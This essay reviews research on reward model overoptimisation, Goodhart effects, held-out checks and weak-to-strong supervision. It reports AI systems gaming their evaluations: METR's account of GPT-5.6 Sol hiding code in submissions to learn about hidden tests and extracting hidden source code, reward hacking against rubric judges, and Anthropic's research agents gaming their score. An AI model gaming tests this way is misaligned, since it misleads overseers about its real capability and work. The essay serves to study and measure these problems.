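Selection does help, because the best-scoring repair of a hundred is worth far more than a random one. However, the surrogate now overrates it by about 18 points, because the repair with the top score is usually both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, normally distributed worth and error:

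E[U | Û = û] = E[U] + (û − E[Û]) · Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(error)].

In the example the two variances are equal, so half of any apparent gain is error.

This can reverse the measured capability gap. If the engineers write one repair per bug, worth 75 points on average, and the surrogate scores those repairs correctly, the AI system's best-of-100 repairs appear to lead by 10.5 points when they actually trail by 7.3. A trusted sample of ordinary AI repairs would not reveal the problem, because the surrogate's mean error on those is zero. To detect it, the maintainers would have to review the repairs the firm chose.

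Choosing among systems has the same effect. Suppose the firm tests 20 versions of its AI system. Their true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tests' errors across versions have a standard deviation of 4 points. The top-scoring version will score about 8 points above the average version, but its true acceptance rate will be less than 2 points above average.

### Selection, training and gaming

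Selection is limited to what a system already writes, so if none of the hundred repairs exploits a weakness in the tests, the firm can't choose one that does.

Training on the surrogate removes this protection because it changes what the system writes. A trick that appeared in one repair in a million can become common if it earns a high score.

A system can also game a test while taking it, even if nobody has used that test to train or select systems. For example, it can find a coding task's hidden tests and write code that passes only those. Earlier training on other tests probably encourages this behaviour.

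The firm needs a different precaution in each case. When it selects among candidates, it knows how many it compared and can review the winner. When it trains a system, it can limit how far the system changes or stop training. To detect gaming, it has to look at how the system reached its answer, which the score doesn't record.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally uses a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to predict which answers they prefer. The reward model is a surrogate for those people. Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the real quality of answers as optimisation continues, but collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people.

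The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. A language model was then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score from n attempts. The gold model scored the results.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model answers exactly like the starting model and grows as their answers differ. For best-of-n it is

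KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward, relative to the starting model, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β how fast that benefit wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives:

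| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/2β. Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. With reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. (That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting model.)

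Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more labels reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The size of the optimised model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be quite wrong for the other.

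Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because under the earlier rule a higher score always means higher expected worth.

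One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score, 0.90, but a lower gold score, −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

So the gold model is itself a surrogate, and not always a good one. The experiment measured how Û − T grows under optimisation, with the gold model supplying T, but it could not measure how T − U changed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

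The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

### How far a given number of labels can go

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but not by what formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified theory the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, no method can gain more than

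σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. At first the limit grows with √K, which is d, as in the earlier experiments. Once K passes roughly log M, the labels don't contain enough information to pick out still better answers. A developer should therefore allow more divergence as the labels accumulate, but only in proportion to their logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

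To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached, while M explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment rules out fast growth much more clearly than it establishes the exact formula. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin.

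The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible prediction of gold reward from the labels, and optimising that proxy harder never does harm on average. Real proxies are overconfident about unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues also used no human ratings, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy (the system that produces the answers).

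### When limiting change helps

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but gave no more gold reward at any given divergence. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

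There is a firmer guarantee for a different kind of divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider surrogates whose scores have a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the things the starting system does. Write ΔU and ΔÛ for the optimised system's gains in average golden utility and average surrogate score, and σ_U and σ_Û for the standard deviations of the two scores under the starting system. Then

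ΔU/σ_U ≥ (1/r) [ΔÛ/σ_Û − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² is one less than the average ratio of the new system's probability of producing an output to the old system's, where the average is taken over the new system's outputs.

Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If training raises the surrogate by 0.4 standard deviations with χ² = 0.25, golden utility must have risen by at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If heavier training raises the surrogate by 0.9 standard deviations with χ² = 4, the bound is −0.375, so golden utility may have risen or fallen.

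A given χ² can raise the surrogate by at most √χ² standard deviations, so with r = 0.8 the guarantee's bound is positive only if training achieves more than 60% of that maximum. For the firm's tests on the AI system's repairs, where r² is about 0.19, the threshold is about 90%. Training that also changes many things unrelated to the score may well fall short. The guarantee also covers only things the starting system sometimes did, because χ² is infinite if the trained system writes a kind of repair that the old one never wrote.

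Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulated environments. In one, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic. Average speed is a reasonable surrogate for short commutes when people drive normally, but optimising it made the cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The table gives the true reward in each environment, where higher is better.

| Environment | Starting policy | Optimised without a penalty | With a χ² penalty |
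|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

These results use the best of several penalty strengths, as judged by the true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way. For language models, a larger reward model again stood in for the true reward, and the ordinary KL penalty did almost as well, at 16.81.

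In the other environments, the choice of what to penalise mattered more. In insulin dosing, penalising changes in individual actions prevented the collapse but did no better than the starting policy. A policy can give only slightly less insulin at each step and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reaches worked much better. This choice is also likely to matter for AI agents that fix bugs over hundreds of small steps.

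### Rare outputs with enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the surrogate occasionally makes huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed error, where the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function. It proves that a system can then earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting system, even though its work is no better.

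Suppose the surrogate overrates a repair from the starting system by more than t points with probability 1/t³. The firm trains a new system that behaves identically, except that 1% of its repairs are overrated by more than 1,000 points. Its average score rises by at least about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.15. If instead 0.01% of its repairs are overrated by more than 100,000 points, the score rises by as much but the divergence is 0.002. The rarer and more extreme the exploit, the less the penalty restrains it. If the errors were light-tailed, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, either change would produce a divergence of about 10.

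The χ² divergence, by contrast, is about 100,000 for the first change and 10 million for the second, so a χ² penalty would rule out both.

A KL penalty is enough when the error is light-tailed and independent of worth. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty then raises utility without limit, provided utility is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. The error must be independent of worth; averaging zero at every level of worth is not enough. Suppose a surrogate scores very good and very bad repairs exactly, but makes large random errors on repairs within one standard deviation of the average. It has no bias at any level of worth, yet nearly all the repairs with extreme scores are middling ones with large errors, so raising the required score can't push their worth more than one standard deviation above average.

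Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both appeared to have light tails, though the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues found comes from dependence between error and true utility rather than from heavy tails, because the features that make a reward model score an answer too highly may also make the answer worse.

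This failure can't occur with pass-or-fail tests or ratings out of ten, because their errors are limited in size, but it can occur with a surrogate that has no upper limit. For example, if the firm rewarded its AI system for making code run faster, one program that skipped its work and finished at once could outweigh thousands of real improvements.

### Gaming the test while taking it

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating, which it counts as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.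 In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual rule. By the most generous rule, the model could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

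None of the rules is right for measuring capability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underrate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The two lower estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

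METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so other surrogates had to replace the one that failed. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. The firm could therefore state plainly what is forbidden, keep the hidden tests where the AI system can't reach them, and read a sample of the system's working. The firm's engineers have little reason to look for hidden tests, so any gaming would raise only the AI system's score and shift the measured gap by the same amount.

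### Checks during optimisation

A surrogate kept out of training can show when the training surrogate is going wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. A judge model rewarded it for each checklist criterion its answer met. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges from different developers graded the same answers by the same checklist, and training never used their grades. The table shows how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three outside judges.

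| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the medical credits gained late in training were wrong, which the 83% agreement rate before training gave little reason to expect. A separate medical benchmark confirmed the problem. With the weaker judge, scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, they were still rising at the end of training.

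*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check and gives a good reason to watch two curves instead of one score. A constant bias towards generosity in either judge raises that judge's whole curve but can't make the two curves diverge.

A held-out surrogate may share the training surrogate's blind spots. Even with the stronger training judge, the outside judges preferred the trained model when they used the checklist, but judges without the checklist preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the checklist mostly rewarded completeness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes optimising several reward models together, which has a similar limit. It protects against mistakes that only one model makes, but models trained on the same labels all learn the mistakes in those labels.

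Collecting fresh trusted judgements after each round of training addresses the problem more directly, because they cover the system's current outputs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, training a reward model and optimising against it. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, especially when each new reward model learned from all the labels so far. The improvement mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Systems that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model was safer but limited how far optimisation could go.

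The formula by Gao and colleagues predicts diminishing gains from adding rounds. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to three adds 1.10βd, but a fourth adds only 0.29βd.

Fresh judgements are expensive, and they only correct the system towards the maintainers' opinion. If the maintainers overrate tidy code, each round trains the AI system to write tidier code, and the error in the trusted judgement grows as well. Wolf and colleagues couldn't observe this, because a larger reward model supplied all their labels.

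The firm also needs a rule for when to stop training. It can't rely on the training score, which peaked at or near the very end of all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, whether or not the answers were still improving. They propose a signal that requires no outside judge. The model writes answers with the checklist in view, and the signal measures how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped absorbing the checklist. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. But it can't detect anything that the checklist leaves out, and the evidence for it comes from only four runs.

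Stopping when the maintainers' acceptance rate falls avoids that problem, but small falls are hard to detect. With 400 reviews before a round and 400 after, the difference between two acceptance rates near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the firm could easily miss a decline of 2 points. A fixed limit on divergence needs no reviews during training, but the right limit depends on the surrogate, the number of labels and the training method. The firm would have to learn it from earlier runs.

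Whichever rule it uses, the firm should not report the score it used to decide when to stop. If it reviews 100 repairs from each of ten equally good versions, with acceptance rates near 50%, the highest-scoring version will appear almost 8 points better than the average by chance alone. To measure the capability gap of the version it keeps, the firm needs a new sample of reviews.

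## Closing a gap with supervisors weaker than the system

Stopping rules and fresh reviews help the firm only while its maintainers can judge the repairs. Kim and colleagues also claim that when a system becomes more capable than its judges, developers can close a moderate capability–capacity gap "without golden signals". A signal here is a training task paired with an answer to learn from. The main evidence comes from experiments in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one.

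### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of human supervisors. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels for a task, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

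They score the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones.

A student can beat its supervisor even though its training rewards it for giving the same answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its general training, so the labels only have to identify the task. Too much training on the weak labels can remove this advantage. A student that matched unlimited weak labels exactly would repeat all of its supervisor's mistakes and have a PGR of 0.

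The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between tasks are still instructive.

| Task | PGR with plain training | With a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding confidence |
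| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | PGR falls | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement | Extra training without labels |

Rewarding confidence means adding a term to the training objective that favours confident answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On some datasets it did nothing or made the student worse.

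Intermediate models can divide the gap into smaller steps, with the smallest model teaching a slightly larger one, which then teaches the next. This worked well for chess, where narrow gaps were much easier to close than wide ones. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with people's preferences.

Preferences gave the poorest results, and they are the task most like the firm's, because both involve judging the quality of open-ended work.

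### The score needs true labels

All three scores in the PGR formula depend on true answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have these for tasks that people can't evaluate. They also consulted true labels many times while developing their methods, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

Developers can use true labels to improve the student as well as measure it. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. A developer without true labels would have had to stop according to the weak labels, which raised it by only about 5 points.

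PGR can therefore be computed only where golden utility has a good stand-in, such as the known answer to an exam question. It is also sensitive to errors in that stand-in, because it divides by a difference that may be small. In the example with scores of 60%, 72% and 80%, overrating the student by 5 points would raise the PGR from 0.6 to 0.85.

### When disagreement means improvement

Without true labels, an evaluator can still measure how much a student disagrees with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount of this disagreement, which they call misfit:

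student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

Each quantity is an average squared difference. The two errors compare predictions with the truth, and misfit compares the student's predictions with the supervisor's. The theorem has four conditions:

- The task is to predict a number, and training minimises the squared difference from the weak labels.
- The rules that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two such rules is also one the student can learn. This is the case when developers train only a model's last linear layer.
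- The true rule is one of those the student can learn.
- Training finds the best possible fit, as it could with unlimited data.

The proof is geometric. Each scoring rule is a point, and similar rules are close together. The rules the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth, while the supervisor's rule may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. Because the region is convex, the directions from that point to the supervisor and to the truth are at least 90 degrees apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality above.

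This explains which mistakes weak supervision can remove. Suppose a supervisor scores repairs with an average squared error of 136, of which 36 comes from overrating tidy code and 100 from unrelated errors that the student can't reproduce. If the student can learn to prefer tidy code, it copies that mistake in full but not the other errors. Its average squared error is then 36, which makes its typical error 6 points, compared with the supervisor's 11.7. More weak labels would not remove the remaining 6 points.

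In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, the improvement almost exactly equaled the misfit. The match was less close when they trained students with eight different supervisors to predict a chemical property of molecules. The students' average errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24 and exceeded the theorem's limit by 0.04 to 0.17. A second theorem allows for such differences by adding terms for limited data and for a student that can't quite represent the truth. The student with the lowest limit was still the best one, but calculating the limit requires knowing the supervisor's true error.

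The most important condition is that the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the better one taught the worse one, misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when both models had little data for their initial training, because the larger model had then learned a less useful representation. The firm therefore can't tell from the models' disagreement alone whether the AI system has improved on its supervisor or failed to learn. Kim and colleagues recognise that on tasks beyond human ability, nobody can determine which of the two models is right.

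Two later papers extend the theory. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves similar results for classification, but notes that they don't guarantee a significant gain with every supervisor. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has no misfit and so no guaranteed gain. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that, under additional conditions, the student's squared error is approximately the ceiling model's error plus the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. This difference therefore estimates how much error weak labels add, but calculating it requires the ceiling model, which must be trained on true labels.

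### Which mistakes a student copies

Kim and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect models of different sizes. They used CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning about short texts, as a task with two possible labels. They flipped a random share of the training labels, trained six models, and measured their accuracy on new questions. The table shows four of the models.

| Training labels flipped | GPT-2 | Phi-3.5-Mini | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
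|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% | 83.8% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| 30% | 58.8% | 77.8% | 59.4% | 76.3% |
| 40% | 57.7% | 76.8% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| 50% | 45.7% | 47.2% | 44.9% | 45.6% |
| 100% | 35.0% | 16.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger models overfit wrong labels and lose accuracy faster. The upper rows partly support this. With 40% of labels flipped, Qwen2.5-7B loses 31 points and the much smaller GPT-2 loses 7. But with 30% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B is still 17.5 points more accurate than GPT-2, and more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Phi-3.5-Mini reaches 76.8% accuracy with labels that are only 60% correct. If those labels had come from a supervisor with 60% accuracy, Phi-3.5-Mini's PGR would be 0.71.

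Every label in the bottom row is flipped, so the labels carry the same information as the true ones, only reversed. The results therefore do not show overfitting to noise. With its answers reversed, Qwen2.5-7B would score 87.9%, about the same as with clean labels. It has learned the reversed task very well, while GPT-2 has learned it poorly.

Random flips also differ from a real supervisor's mistakes because they follow no pattern, so a student can reproduce them only by memorising individual examples. A supervisor's mistakes usually depend on the question, and a student can learn the pattern behind them. Burns and colleagues used mistakes of this kind and found that larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones did. Even so, students trained in the plain way often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes.

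The two studies therefore conflict on whether size makes copying worse, and neither used human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's, because they will have learned a great deal about how people behave. If the firm trained its AI system on the maintainers' verdicts, the system might become very good at predicting what a maintainer would say about a repair, including when the maintainer would be wrong.

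Leaving out the weaker supervisor doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also had models rank several of their own answers by confidence, then trained the models on those rankings. On the reading test QuALITY, the smallest model gained 0.9 points, while the largest fell from 61.6% to 53.7%.

### Automated research on weak supervision

In 2026, AI agents found much better weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem at Anthropic. A weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined working time and cost about $18,000.

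The agents had no true labels in their workspaces, but they could send a student's predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the true labels and returned the PGR. True labels therefore guided the choice of method, even though the students did not train on them. The result is good evidence that a method can close nearly all of the gap using these weak labels, but not that anyone could have found the method without the true labels. The PGR of 0.97 is probably also a little too high, because the agents could keep the best of many scores.

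One of the methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, resembles the latent-class methods that statisticians use when they have no reference. It estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, based on the teacher's confidence and on whether the untrained student agrees. It combines this estimate with the student's prediction to produce a corrected label, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the process. Like other latent-class methods, it is likely to fail when the teacher and student make the same mistake.

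The methods transferred to new tasks with mixed success. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues allowed some tuning of settings for the new tasks but no changes to the methods.

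Wen and colleagues applied the method based on corrected labels to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and the score rose by only half a point, which could be due to chance. They think the model's own preferences between answers were too weak for the method to use, and that a better way of asking for them might help. They tried only one method, so this doesn't show that the others would fail. But a developer with no true labels would not have known that the method had stopped working.

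Some agents gamed the score. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, one ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but the score alone would not have distinguished them from real progress. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented gaming only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

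In a follow-up published in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. These benchmarks are surrogates, so Claude could raise the scores by increasing the surrogate error as well as by improving the models' real performance.

### What remains when the measured gap is zero

Even if training closes the measured capability–capacity gap completely, some of the true gap may remain. Write e_U for the error in the estimate of D_U, the AI's lead over humans in capability, and e_C for the error in the estimate of D_C, its lead in capacity. When the measured gap reaches zero, the two estimates are equal:

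D_U + e_U = D_C + e_C.

The true gap is therefore

|D_U − D_C| = |e_C − e_U|.

If the errors are no larger than ε_U and ε_C, the remaining gap can be as large as ε_U + ε_C.

Suppose the AI's true lead is 30 points in capacity and 10 points in capability. The firm estimates the capacity lead correctly but overstates the capability lead by 8 points, and trains the system until the two estimates match.

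| | Before training | After, if the error stays at 8 | After, if the error grows to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability lead | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| True capability lead | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Measured gap | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| True gap | 20 | 8 | 15 |

If the error grew to 20, the firm would still measure a gap of zero, even though the system's true lead had not changed. Training on the same surrogate that measures the gap makes such growth more likely, for the reasons that lead to overoptimisation.

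Capacity estimates tend to be too low, which can leave more of the gap open. If the firm understates the capacity lead by 5 points, it stops training at a measured capability lead of 25. With the capability error still at 8, the true capability lead is then 17, and 13 points of the gap remain.

### Do capability and capacity share a scale?

These calculations assume that D_U and D_C use the same units. If they don't, the gap has no definite size. For example, a capability lead of 10 on a 100-point scale is a lead of 30 on a 300-point scale. If the capacity lead is 30 on some unrelated scale, the firm could appear to close the gap just by rescaling capability.

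Kim and colleagues call capacity "potentially measurable" and suggest tracking the gap by probing what a model knows. Probing might show that a model knows 95% of the facts in some collection, but not how much better its repairs would be if it used them all.

Weak-to-strong experiments offer a better solution by defining capacity as the score a system would reach after training on true labels, so capacity and capability are both scores on the same task. PGR then measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and that capacity the student closes. To compare capacities, the firm would also need a ceiling for its engineers, such as how well they would do after excellent training.

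This common scale exists only where true labels do, and even there the ceiling can be wrong. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict preferences. It scored 228 out of 400 on RewardBench after training on the original labels, which was the supposed ceiling, but 256 after training on labels from a smaller model. The ceiling also depends on the training method and the data, although capacity was supposed to be a property of the system.

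### From measuring a gap to closing it

For work that people can assess, Kim and colleagues are right that surrogates can approximate D_U. Even if surrogates could do this for all work, developers might still be unable to close the gap.

A measured gap is a single number, while training needs information about individual outputs. The firm might know that its AI system's acceptance rate is 17 points below the engineers' without knowing which unreviewed repairs are bad or how to improve them. Critics object that people can't supervise systems more capable than themselves, and Kim and colleagues reply that D_U can be approximated without golden labels. An approximation would help a developer find out whether the gap had closed, but the critics are asking where the training signals would come from.

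Measurement can help indirectly if the firm tries several training methods and keeps the one that narrows the measured gap most, much as Anthropic's agents did. But those agents had a score based on true labels. With a surrogate score, the firm would partly be selecting methods that increase the surrogate's error.

The claim depends on high-quality supervision, and Kim and colleagues concede that current methods, including weak-to-strong training, do not guarantee it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, treat this condition as the main problem. They define superalignment as learning at scale from noisy labels when a task is too complex for experts to label and the model is stronger than the experts. They consider it an open question which information from a weaker supervisor is useful and how a stronger model can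 learn from it without being misled.

Kim and colleagues cite, as evidence that such supervision is possible, models that solve the hardest of five levels of maths problems after training only on easier ones. The result is encouraging, but because the easier problems came with correct answers, it supports the narrower claim that golden signals on easy tasks can improve work on hard ones. Researchers could confirm the improvement because they also knew the answers to the hard problems.

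Kim and colleagues also propose a gradual path. Each model in a series teaches a slightly more capable one on slightly harder tasks. Between rounds, developers look for harmful behaviour and train the model to avoid it. Whether mistakes accumulate depends on the PGR. Suppose the first model scores 60% and the next three have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%.

| PGR at every step | Second model | Third model | Fourth model | Fourth model taught directly by the first |
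|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 66.0% | 74.4% | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 62.9% | 65.6% | 63.0% |

With a PGR of 0.6, small steps work better than one large step, and no model falls more than 6.7 points below its ceiling, however long the series continues. But with a PGR of 0.1, roughly what plain training achieved on people's preferences, each model falls further below its ceiling than the one before. A gradual approach can therefore work only if the PGR stays high, and developers can't measure the PGR once they run out of true labels.

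The proposal relies on choosing steps of the right size. Kim and colleagues argue that a gap can be too wide or too narrow, but give no way to recognise a "moderate" one in advance. Experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that the right gap depends on the task, because wider gaps lowered the PGR in chess but not on language tasks. Kim and colleagues would adjust each step using evaluations of the system's capacity and utility, so errors in those evaluations would affect every round.

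They also propose combining supervision from different models and people, which should help when the supervisors make different mistakes. However, in the experiment they cite for this, which used the RewardBench scores, each student learned from a single model's labels, so the experiment did not test whether combining supervisors helps. They acknowledge that none of the models they trained had more than 7 billion parameters.

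A more basic limitation is that the claim, as worded, covers only systems that have more capacity than humans but are still less capable than humans. People can still provide good examples for such a system because they can do the work better than it can, and Kim and colleagues say that true answers remain available while a system is below human level. The claim does not cover systems that already outperform their supervisors, which are the ones superalignment is meant for.

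To test a version of the claim that applies to stronger systems, the firm could train its AI system on verdicts by junior engineers whose judgement is worse than the system's. It would have to keep the maintainers' verdicts out of training, and choose the training method and stopping rule before looking at them. The PGR would then measure how much weak human supervision achieves without better labels. A high PGR would be a reason to let maintainers supervise a system that surpasses them, if their mistakes about its work resemble those junior engineers make now.
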